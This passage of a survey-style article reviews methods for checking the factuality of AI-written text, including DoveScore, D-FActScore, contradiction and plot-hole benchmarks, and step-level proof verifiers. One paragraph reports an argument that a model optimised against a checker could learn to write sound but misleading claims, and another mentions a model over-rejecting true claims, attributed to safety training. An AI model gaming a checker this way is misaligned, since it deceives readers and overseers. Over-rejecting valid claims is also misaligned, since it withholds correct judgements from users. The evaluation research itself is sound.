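| FActScore with gpt-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore (checks each sentence) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen-3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| gpt-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
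| DoveScore with gpt-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore performed at chance, as the formula predicts. The same model reached 64.23, almost 14 points higher but still poor, when it read the whole summary and gave one score. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 58.71, and the smallest models, with fewer than four billion parameters, were close to chance.

The scores in the fifties may overstate how well these methods work. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share and ignores their order, yet it scored almost 54. The true and false summaries must therefore differ slightly in wording, probably because people wrote the original summaries and a model wrote the false ones. Some of AlignScore's lead over chance may come from the same difference. Its score hardly changes between the easy and extreme levels, which we would not expect from a method that detects reordering.

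### Adding a check on the order of events

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DoveScore, which keeps the splitting but puts back some of what it loses. A model first separates event facts, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation", from descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", for which order is irrelevant. It checks each fact against the source. Then it arranges the correct events twice, once as they happened in the source and once as the summary presents them, and the order score is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists. The final score is

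DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D,

where S_E is the share of event facts that are correct, S_EO is the order score, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, and α is the share of all facts that are events.

Suppose the summary of the dispute also contains four correct descriptive facts about the flat, so that α is 0.5. In the original order, the summary scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 100%. Reversing the order completely reduces the order score to 0 and the total to 50%, so DoveScore detects the change in order, which FActScore can't.

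Swapping only the first two events, so that the tenant stops paying rent before the landlord turns off the heating, gives an order score of 5/6 and a total of almost 92%. This changes who started the dispute but lowers the total by only 8 points, because DoveScore counts all inverted pairs equally. That may be why DoveScore did poorly on the extreme lies, where it scored slightly below the same model reading the whole text.

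Zheng and colleagues emphasise that DoveScore beats the earlier fine-grained methods by more than 8 points and FActScore by almost 15. But its average is only about one point above that of gpt-4o-mini reading the whole summary, so it mainly recovers the performance lost by splitting the summary. Unlike a single overall score, it also provides a list of facts that a user can inspect.

DoveScore still doesn't detect omissions. If the summary leaves out the heating and begins with the unpaid rent, the remaining three events are correct and in the right order, so they score 100%, even though the tenant still appears to have started the dispute. DoveScore can also miss a false "because" between two events in the right order. The method also depends on a model to sort the events correctly, and Zheng and colleagues call this sorter critical and underexplored.

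DoveScore was tested only with gpt-4o-mini, and only on English stories that the same model had rewritten. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models. A stronger model would probably be better at judging the whole text and at sorting events. But it couldn't raise FActScore above 50, because even flawless verification would give the true and reordered versions the same score.

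### Two people in one biography

Besides order, splitting a text into facts discards whether those facts are about the same person. Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley, one a swimmer and the other known for American football. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, and the model described a single man with the swimmer's birth date (in 1936) and the other man's death date (in 1970). No such man existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

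If the user had asked about the swimmer, the date of death would be a local error. But the user gave only a name, so the error is in the combination of dates, and changing either one could fix it, as with the two friends and the two gates.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people share, averaging 4.6 people each. They gave models Wikipedia passages, often about more than one of those people, and asked for a biography. They scored the results with D-FActScore, a modified version of FActScore. It first groups the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group, and counts a fact as supported only if that article supports it. One biography of a John Hemming, which combined the lives of three men, scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore.

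Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% to 92.1%, Tulu's (an open model) from 91.9% to 83.2%, and Llama-13b-chat's from 94.8% to 78.4%. Each of Llama's biographies seemed to describe one person, but on average combined facts about 1.7 people. ChatGPT's covered 2.3 people on average, and readers could distinguish 2.2 of them, so it usually made clear that it was describing different people.

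The change of method also reversed the ranking of two models, with Llama 2.9 points ahead of Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points behind on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which made its facts individually accurate, while Tulu copied less and was better at keeping facts about different people separate. A developer choosing by FActScore would have picked the model that misled readers more often. Citations don't solve the problem either, since each sentence can cite an article that supports it even when the articles are about different people.

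These are 2023 models, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often current ones merge people, but the flaw in the scoring rule doesn't depend on the model. D-FActScore fixes it only for shared names. It would miss Chiang and Lee's example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Chiang and Lee left this kind of error for later work.

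### True statements that imply something false

Readers routinely infer links that a text never states. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses the sentence "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Most readers will infer that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both halves are true.

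Some checkers translate claims into formal logic and accept those that are sound, meaning that they follow validly from true premises. If such a checker knows that tariffs for France will go up 10%, it will accept the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A or B" follows from A. But a reader will think that other countries might face the increase, which the premise doesn't support. The checker will also accept "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%". Readers tend to take this to mean that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase, but the increase will happen either way.

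Each tariff claim misleads within one sentence, and rewriting that sentence would fix it, so these are not spread-out errors. They show that a checker that tests only for truth can miss a misleading claim even when it sees the whole claim. The sentence about John becomes a spread-out error if a writer puts the fight and the decision in separate sentences, as in the dispute between landlord and tenant. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether each post in a series is true from how far the posts together support a conclusion.

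Chan and colleagues suggest a remedy called claim expansion. A model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, the checker tests each of them, and the claim's score is the share that pass. For the reversed summary of the dispute, the list might include "The landlord changed the locks because the tenant broke a window", which the source contradicts. Fact-by-fact checking can then catch a false impression left by the whole text, because the model has written that impression out as a statement.

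They have not tested the idea, and it faces a difficulty that they raise against other proposals in the same paper. Many reasonable inferences are not logically valid. From "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%", a reader may fairly infer that the Fed might not. That conclusion doesn't follow by logic alone, so a strict checker would mark down an honest claim. The model might also list conclusions that no reader would draw, or miss the one that most readers would.

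Chan and colleagues argue that developers could optimise a model to get past a checker, and the model could then learn to write claims that are sound but misleading. They are replying to the objection that nobody needs to guard against such subtle cases because people who want to deceive can simply lie. Their scenario is speculative, but it resembles the concern about RLHF, which doesn't penalise faults that raters overlook.

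### Does splitting help with ordinary errors?

Fact-by-fact checking is still useful. Its main appeal is that anyone can audit it. A reader who doubts a score of 80% can compare the six failed facts with the source and dispute any of the verdicts. It also works well for local errors. These were common in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, where annotators found no support for 43% of InstructGPT's facts.

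Leaving claims whole can also lead to errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring mistake in which its system treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

Models also seem fairly good at splitting text into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims. A manual check of 120 passages in *VetScore* found problems with 11 of the splits (9%), mostly minor, and no invented or missing claims. Careless splitting alone therefore can't explain the failures on MontageLie, since even a perfect list of facts would lack their order.

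Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate is less clear. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites two systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, that reported gains from it. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost, and advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) also noted that some studies had found improvements and others declines. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that the result depends on how finely a system splits and which verifier it uses, which may partly explain the mixed findings.

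Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer another explanation, which is that splitting a claim helps only if each part comes with its own evidence. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators judge each small claim and mark the sentences that settled it. The model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each original rumour was true or false. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

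The model scored 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when given the small claims, the annotators' verdicts on them and the matching evidence. When it instead got the full evidence repeated after every small claim, it scored 0.587, which was not a statistically significant gain over no splitting. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection of claims with neither matched evidence nor human verdicts, splitting reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

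The gain on the rumours also depended on having correct verdicts for the parts. When Akhter and colleagues kept the matched evidence but removed the annotators' verdicts, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.549, below the score without splitting. A working fact-checker doesn't start with correct verdicts, so 0.627 is better read as an upper limit on the score to expect in practice.

These studies mostly test whether splitting helps a checker judge claims whose truth depends on their parts. Even if it clearly does, it would not help with the dispute or with Dick Hanley, where every part is true. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that preserved truth might lose what the original claim implied.

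A checker could try to recover what is lost by adding relations between facts to its list, as DoveScore does with time and D-FActScore with identity. But a text with 40 facts has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and any of these combinations might mislead. A checker that works from a list can't practically test them all, so someone has to decide in advance which relations to check.

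## Does reading the whole answer at once solve the problem?

A reviewer who reads the whole answer doesn't have to decide in advance which relations between facts to check, because the text still contains all of them. Even so, gpt-4o-mini scored only about 64 out of 100 on MontageLie when it read each summary whole.

A reviewer can miss a conflict between two passages by not receiving one of them or by reading both without connecting them. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) prevents only the first problem.

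### A shortcut that passes ordinary tests

The most direct evidence on the second kind of failure comes from tests where a model gets a claim together with all the evidence about it. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, start from a strict rule for such cases. Suppose a claim about a clinical trial says that patients can join if they have a certain type of breast cancer, if the tumour is larger than 2 cm, and whatever their nationality. Each of these is a constraint, and the evidence has to support all of them. In symbols, with E for the evidence:

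accept claim c if, for every constraint cᵢ in c, some S ⊆ E supports cᵢ; otherwise reject c.

Logicians call this a closed-world rule, because a lack of support counts against the claim. The more lenient open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it.

A model could also take a shortcut and check only the most prominent constraint, c*, which is the one that the evidence addresses most directly:

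accept claim c if some single e ∈ E supports c*; otherwise reject c.

Liu and colleagues prove that many existing benchmarks can't distinguish the shortcut, which checks one constraint, from the full rule, which checks them all. The benchmarks make false claims by altering one prominent element, such as by changing a number or reversing a trend. If the altered claim says that tumours must be larger than 5 cm, the full rule rejects it because that constraint fails, and the shortcut rejects it because that is the constraint it checks. Both accept a true claim because every constraint has support, so models using either rule get the same score.

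When the prominent constraint is supported but a less prominent one is false, the shortcut accepts the claim and the full rule rejects it. A model that does worse on such claims may be using the shortcut, or it may be trying to check every constraint but often making mistakes when combining evidence. Such mistakes would also lower accuracy, since the less prominent constraints are by definition the ones that the evidence addresses less directly. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the model must be using the shortcut by default. Further experiments are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

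### Harder false claims

To build such claims, Liu and colleagues took true claims from three benchmarks, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. For each claim, GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the evidence, three relations that each connect at least two facts, and three conclusions that each draw on at least two relations. It then falsified one relation or conclusion, left the facts unchanged, and wrote a claim based on the altered version. One author checked the results and kept 203 claims about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts.

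One chart compares two systems at nine levels of noise. The true claim is that the first system scores about 0.37 and the second about 0.22 at one of these levels. The harder false claim is that the first system keeps a similar lead across most noise levels. The prominent part of this claim is still right, and a reader has to follow both curves across the chart to find the error.

The table covers five of the eight commercial models. It gives the percentage of the benchmarks' ordinary false claims that each model rejected, then the percentage of the harder ones. The last column gives the percentage of true chart claims that each model accepted.

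| Model | Trials | Tables | Charts | True chart claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 | 55.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 | 78.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 | 75.6 |

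All eight models did worse on the harder claims in all three domains. With about 200 claims in each group, a single drop of two points could easily be chance, but drops in all 24 comparisons could not. (The paper's text gives the drops on trials as 3.0 to 12.7 points, while its results table shows 5.4 to 14.2.) Size didn't remove the gap. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims about trials and 73.4% of the harder ones. The harder claims also tend to be longer, so Liu and colleagues rewrote some ordinary false claims in a longer, more formal style. Models rejected these about as often as before, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

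On charts, GPT-5.4 leads Gemini 3.0 Flash by 27 points on the harder false claims, but it also wrongly rejects 44% of the true ones. On a set with equal numbers of true claims and harder false ones, GPT-5.4 would be right about 72% of the time and Gemini about 68%. Most of GPT-5.4's lead comes from rejecting more claims of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes Claude models refuse too readily, but they did not test that explanation.

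These experiments test spread-out evidence, which is not quite the same as a spread-out error. Given the chart, the claim about most noise levels is wrong by itself, and rewriting it is enough to fix the error, so the error is local. Sometimes even the evidence is in one place. GPT-5-mini was instructed to write claims that no single sentence could refute, but in the paper's own example, the claim is that women can enrol in a trial "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background", and one line of the eligibility criteria admits only Japanese women. The results are still relevant to whole-answer review, because a reviewer must also be able to combine passages to find a conflict within the answer.

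### Facts, relations and stricter instructions

A model might accept a harder false claim because it overlooks the relevant facts, or because it finds them but doesn't see what they imply together. To distinguish these causes, Liu and colleagues gave eight models increasing amounts of help.

The first kind of help was the five facts alone. Across the models, this made little difference on trials, helped slightly on tables and reduced accuracy on charts. Adding the three relations between the facts brought gains in all three domains. Adding the conclusions as well brought the models close to full marks on trials and tables, but on charts it only returned them to their unaided level. Liu and colleagues suggest that verbal descriptions interfere with looking at a chart, but this is also a guess.

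The pattern suggests that finding facts is not the main difficulty. It is weaker evidence that models can combine facts once they have some guidance, because the hints sometimes contained the answer. The models received the true relations, and many of the false claims were made by falsifying one of them, so a model could reject a claim by noticing that it contradicted the hint. The experiment does show that models can use a relation when it is stated for them, but often fail to work it out from the facts.

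Telling a model to be stricter had a more limited effect. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash four sets of instructions. Two stated the open-world rule and two the closed-world rule, and one of each pair also told the model to break the claim into parts before judging it. Under the strict instructions, Gemini rejected more of the harder false claims, but also more of the true ones. Even with the strictest version, which required it to list every part and find support for each, Gemini rejected the harder false claims less often than the ordinary ones.

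On an ROC curve, the results for the different instructions lie along a single line from lenient to strict, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's result falls on it too. Liu and colleagues infer that the two models reason equally well and differ only in how readily they reject. One point on another model's curve is weak evidence for that. It is better supported that a developer who only changes the instructions exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Training had a similar effect in a smaller trial, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the harder examples became more inclined to reject claims in general.

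A model may also correctly reject an answer but give the wrong reason, which directs the reader to the wrong place. In a side experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, solved difficult science and mathematics problems and then checked its own solutions. It rejected 75 of its wrong science answers but identified the real mistake in only 19 of them (25%). With the strict rule, it rejected 88 and identified the mistake in 24 (27%).

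### Contradictions inside one document

A reviewer often has no outside evidence and must notice where the answer contradicts itself. Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023), in *CONTRADOC*, built a test of this from news articles, stories and Wikipedia pages. They used GPT-4 to write a statement that contradicted something in a document, then added it to the document or replaced the original statement with it. People checked that the contradiction was real. For example, one article says all the kidney donors are aged between 20 and 45, and the altered version also mentions a donor aged 70.

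The set has 449 contradictory documents and 442 without a contradiction, none longer than about 2,200 tokens. Annotators recorded how far apart the contradictory statements were. In 73 documents they were in the same sentence, in 220 they were at most four sentences apart, and in 155 they were farther apart. So only about a third of the contradictory documents require a reader to connect distant passages. A contradiction within one sentence is a local error that a reviewer commenting on individual sentences could catch.

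GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested and could outperform people, but Li and colleagues still judged it unreliable. They emphasise most that models were much better at noticing contradictions about facts than about emotions or points of view, such as a rescue team that searches "worriedly" in one place and "happily" in another. They also cite psychological research from the early 1990s which found that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart.

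A model passes the stricter versions of the test if it names the altered sentence, even if it doesn't name the sentence that the altered one contradicts. A localised critique that mentions only half of the conflict can therefore get full marks. More than two years later, in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no dataset that required a model to name more than one sentence per document, and built one from ContraDoc with two inconsistent sentences in each document.

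Tan and colleagues also tried to make a model keep looking after its first finding. The model names the inconsistent sentences, a program deletes them, and the model reads what is left, repeating this until it reports no more problems. A last pass removes doubtful findings. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this located the planted sentences better than other prompting methods, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency at all. Deletion can also leave a spread-out error only partly identified. If two sentences conflict and the program deletes one, the other no longer conflicts with anything, so the document is repaired even though the model may not have identified the whole conflict. The researchers left the effect of document length for later work.

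### Plot holes and the length of a story

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested the effect of length and whether models could name both sides of a conflict. They planted plot holes in old short stories by taking a fact from the first act, having a model rewrite the later acts as if that fact were false, and attaching the rewritten acts to the original first act. In one example, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he says he "did not see them again". Soon afterwards they are standing near him while two men carry in a corpse. A writer could fix the story by deleting the narrator's remark or taking the girls out of every later scene.

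The main set has 207 flawed stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 stories averaging 2,703 words. Accuracy measures how often a model correctly classifies a story as having a plot hole or not. If the model reports a plot hole, it must also list the sentences that contain the error and the sentences they contradict. The location score counts a flawed story as correct only if the model lists sentences that match the planted conflict. A program that always answers "no error" scores 50% on both measures, because half the stories are sound.

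| Reviewer | Accuracy, short | Location score, short | Accuracy, long | Location score, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (50 short stories) | 76% | 0.68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 0.67 | 56% | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 0.65 | 61% | 0.53 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 0.47 | 45% | 0.07 |
| Checker that compares sentence pairs | 53% | 0.04 | 48% | 0.00 |
| Always "no error" | 50% | 0.50 | 51% | 0.51 |

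The best model matched people on the short stories. On the long ones, which are still only a few pages, no model did much better than the program that never reports anything. Length may not be the only reason, since the long stories came from a different collection and were all fairy tales. Within the short set, longer stories were harder for all 14 model configurations that Ahuja and colleagues compared. The correlations were weak, mostly between −0.1 and −0.2, though 13 of them were statistically significant.

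People and models also made different mistakes on the short stories. When people reported a plot hole, they were right 84% of the time, and they found 64% of the planted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reports were right 73% of the time, and it found 83% of the planted plot holes. People mostly overlooked details, whereas models misinterpreted motives, got wrong who was still alive, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a mistake.

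Searching thoroughly for contradictions can't replace understanding the story. The checker that compares sentence pairs, a small model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences, examined every ordered pair in each story. It flagged every flawed story, but also nearly every sound one. Many sentences seem to conflict when read without the events in between, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. A story of 50 sentences has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. If a checker were wrong about only one pair in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 91% of sound stories of that length.

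Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. When o3-mini went from low to high effort, it wrote more than five times as much reasoning, but its location score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 on short stories and from 0.46 to 0.07 on long ones. On the long stories, high effort led it to report far more plot holes, most of them in the wrong place or in stories that had none. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often form a mistaken suspicion early and keep building on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on short stories, where extra reasoning raised its score from 0.55 to 0.66.

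All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published scores for later ones, so we can't judge from these figures how well current models find plot holes.

The same researchers used their best detector to look for plot holes in text written by models. It reported plot holes in 31% of the original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the summaries that models wrote of them. The detector makes mistakes, so the difference matters more than either percentage. In one story, a dragon is in a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince while still asleep. The sleep and the chase are both in the original story, but they conflict when the summary leaves out the waking. *Lost in Stories* (2026) extends this kind of study to long stories written by models. It uses a model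 to find the inconsistencies, so its counts will miss any between statements that the model fails to connect.

### Claims that depend on a whole book

Some conflicts can't be reduced to two passages. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel. One backstory for Faria, a prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, says that his expertise in poisons came from studying an Indian medical text in Goa. No sentence in the novel denies this, but Faria never shows such expertise and doesn't speak Hindi, so a reader who knows the whole story will find it implausible.

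The test has 795 backstories for characters from 13 books. Annotators who knew the books well found 361 of them contradictory, and for 267 of these (74%) the problem was with the plot, the character's motives or the style as a whole rather than one detail. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on a measure that averages F1 for the two possible answers, while people scored 81.7 on part of the test. Models often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and when Yu and colleagues took the reasoning into account, the gap between models and people exceeded 30 points.

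Gemini scored 65.1 without any text from the novel, relying on what it remembered from training. When a search program added the 40 passages that seemed most relevant, its score fell to 60.7, while GPT-4o's rose from 57.8 to 62.9. These results show that memory and a selection of passages are not enough for the task, but they don't measure how well a model would do if it were given the entire book.

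*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced an earlier test, NoCha, which uses pairs of claims that people wrote about novels they had read. Yu and colleagues report that models had largely solved the public part of NoCha by August 2025. This may reflect real progress at reading long texts, but Yu and colleagues offer another explanation, that NoCha's claims resemble plot summaries and newer models may have been trained on the books.

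### Errors in research papers

Scientific papers are closer to the answers a critic has to review, because their claims, methods and results are supposed to support each other. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 papers on artificial intelligence, each in its own copy. They first had a model draw a graph connecting each paper's main claims to its secondary claims, evidence and experimental details. They then altered statements at different distances from the main claims and asked automatic reviewers for an ordinary review of each copy.

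Their own system reads the main text three times, first for an outline, then for detail, and finally to write the review. When it wrote four reviews of each paper, at least one of them reported the contradiction in more than 70% of cases where a main claim had been altered. This was about four times the rate of the next best existing system. All the systems found fewer contradictions the further these were from the main claims, except in one small group of papers.

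Distance in this graph measures how much a statement matters to the paper, so two contradictory passages can be close in the graph but ten pages apart in the text. The decline therefore doesn't show that models have trouble connecting distant passages. A model reviewer may also notice an inconsistency in a minor setting and leave it out, as a human reviewer would. This habit is harmful when an error consists of many small shortfalls spread across the answer, because each one looks too minor to mention.

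Teo and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the reading procedure from that of the model. They replaced the GPT model in an older, simpler system with Claude Sonnet 4, the model their own system uses. This improved detection considerably, and the three readings brought a further large gain. But the older system normally cuts off long papers, and the version with Claude received the full text. Part of the improvement they credit to the better model may therefore come from giving it the whole paper.

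Success on planted contradictions carried over poorly to real mistakes. On a set of papers that their authors had withdrawn because of errors, the three-pass system raised a concern similar to the author's stated reason in 26% of cases, compared with 5% to 18% for the other systems. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the systems' usual field, and some authors gave only a vague reason for withdrawing. Many of the errors were also probably not contradictions, since a step in a proof can be invalid without contradicting anything else in the paper.

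## What if an argument is wrong but no single step looks wrong?

An argument can be wrong without contradicting itself, because its conclusion may simply not follow from what came before. To catch this, developers often use step-level verification, in which a verifier judges each step in turn and the solution passes only if every step passes. If vᵢ is 1 when the verifier accepts step i and 0 when it rejects it, then

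verdict = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ,

and a single rejected step makes the verdict 0.

Step verification is stricter than fact-by-fact checking, and it also checks whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, not just whether each statement is true.

A wrong deductive proof must contain at least one bad step, because if the starting points are true and every step follows, the conclusion is true too. In practice, the verifier also has to recognise the bad step when it reaches it, usually having seen only the earlier steps. That is hard when the proof leaves something out, or when an early choice only looks wrong later.

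### A proof that leaves out a case

Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3, for any whole number n, and offers this proof:

1. If n is a multiple of 3, then n² + n is too, so n² + n + 1 leaves a remainder of 1.
2. If n is one less than a multiple of 3, then n + 1 is a multiple of 3. So is n(n + 1), which equals n² + n, and the remainder is again 1.
3. Therefore n² + n + 1 is never divisible by 3.

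Steps 1 and 2 are correct, but the proof skips the numbers that are one more than a multiple of 3. The number 1 is one of them, and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

A verifier that only checks the algebra will find nothing wrong. One that checks whether step 3 follows must recognise that steps 1 and 2 cover only two of the three cases. This format lets it attach the criticism to step 3, but finding the omission requires comparing all three steps.

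Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, describe two real mistakes of this sort in answers to olympiad problems. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 had to deal with every number that isn't an even integer, but considered only those made up of an odd integer and a fraction of at least 2/3. Its proof says nothing about 2.2, for instance. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials were equal at one point and treated them as equal everywhere. (x² and x + 2 are both 4 when x is 2, but they differ when x is 3.)

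Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted both steps. Human annotators rejected both and explained what was missing, so it was possible to report the problem within the step-by-step format. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate a pattern they had noticed, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is.

### How well models judge steps

Hard2Verify tests step-level verifiers on difficult mathematics. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. They kept 200 solutions, with a total of 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of whom had advanced degrees in mathematics, judged every step. The work took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review. The annotators accepted 1,080 steps and rejected 780.

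A step passed only if it was correct and properly justified, and any step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong. The 780 rejected steps are therefore not 780 separate mistakes. For example, the answer that gave the wrong volume for a tank and then used it correctly in four calculations would have five wrong steps.

Under the strict rule, only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout, even though more than half of its steps were correct.

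The verifiers had three tasks: judge each step, judge the whole solution and name the first wrong step. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the share of correct items that a verifier accepted and the share of wrong items that it caught, so it is low if either share is low. In the last column, a verifier gets credit for a wrong solution only if it correctly names the first wrong step.

| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
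|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weaker verifiers failed by approving nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues also published the ordinary average of the two shares, so we can calculate each share from the two averages. Llama accepted 98% of the correct steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted over 97% of the correct steps and rejected 44% of the wrong ones.

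Every verifier in the table was better at detecting that a solution was wrong than at locating its first error. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since locating the error means choosing among about nine steps rather than between two verdicts. But asking for a verdict on every step, and taking the first rejected step as the location, raised GPT-5's score on the third task from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, though it lowered the scores of several weaker models.

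Verifiers looked much better on easier tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, a model trained specifically to score steps. It scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with easier problems and weaker solvers, but 37.3 here.

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for judging steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly changed the result. Pandit and colleagues suggest that verification is sequential, so a model gains more from thinking longer about each step than from making several rushed attempts. Another possible reason is that the attempts make the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

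They also draw some optimism from finding that models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right. This shows only that the models did better than a verifier that approves every step. Such a verifier would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that the model had got right, so the two shares would be equal.

### Mistakes that surface later

Suppose a firm has a large van and a small van, and has to deliver a piano and some chairs at the same time. The piano fits only in the large van. A model writes, "Step 1: put the chairs in the large van. Step 2: put the piano in the small van."

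A verifier that reads forward may well accept step 1, since the chairs do fit, and reject step 2. But changing step 2 alone can't fix the plan, because the only van that can take the piano is full of chairs. The wrong choice was in step 1, and correcting it and redoing what follows solves the problem. By the earlier test, this is therefore a local error, even though it shows up in step 2.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, built a verifier called PRO to find the origin of such errors. It works in three stages:

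1. PRO checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, as an ordinary verifier does, and also whether it gives a proper basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again.
2. A model reads the complete solution and proposes a shortlist of up to five possible origins. The shortlist must include the place where the trouble first showed.
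3. PRO rewrites each suspect step and checks whether the new version fits what comes before and after. A model then uses the results to choose the most likely origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that a verifier using only the forward check can't always identify the point where their two checks together would first raise an alarm. This is close to true by definition, because the second check uses information that the first lacks. The result doesn't show that the additional alarms are correct. In a proof by cases, for example, the second case doesn't rest on the first, so a check on neighbouring steps might flag a valid proof.

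One example is a medical question about why a ten-year-old boy has developed diabetes. Step 2 makes a causal claim too early. Steps 3 and 4 discuss genes and immune cells sensibly, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. A forward verifier called GoV flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, where the benchmark's designers had planted the error. The example isn't ideal, because it is hard to see how the claim in step 2 would lead to the wrong substance in step 5, and a reader could reasonably count these as two separate mistakes.

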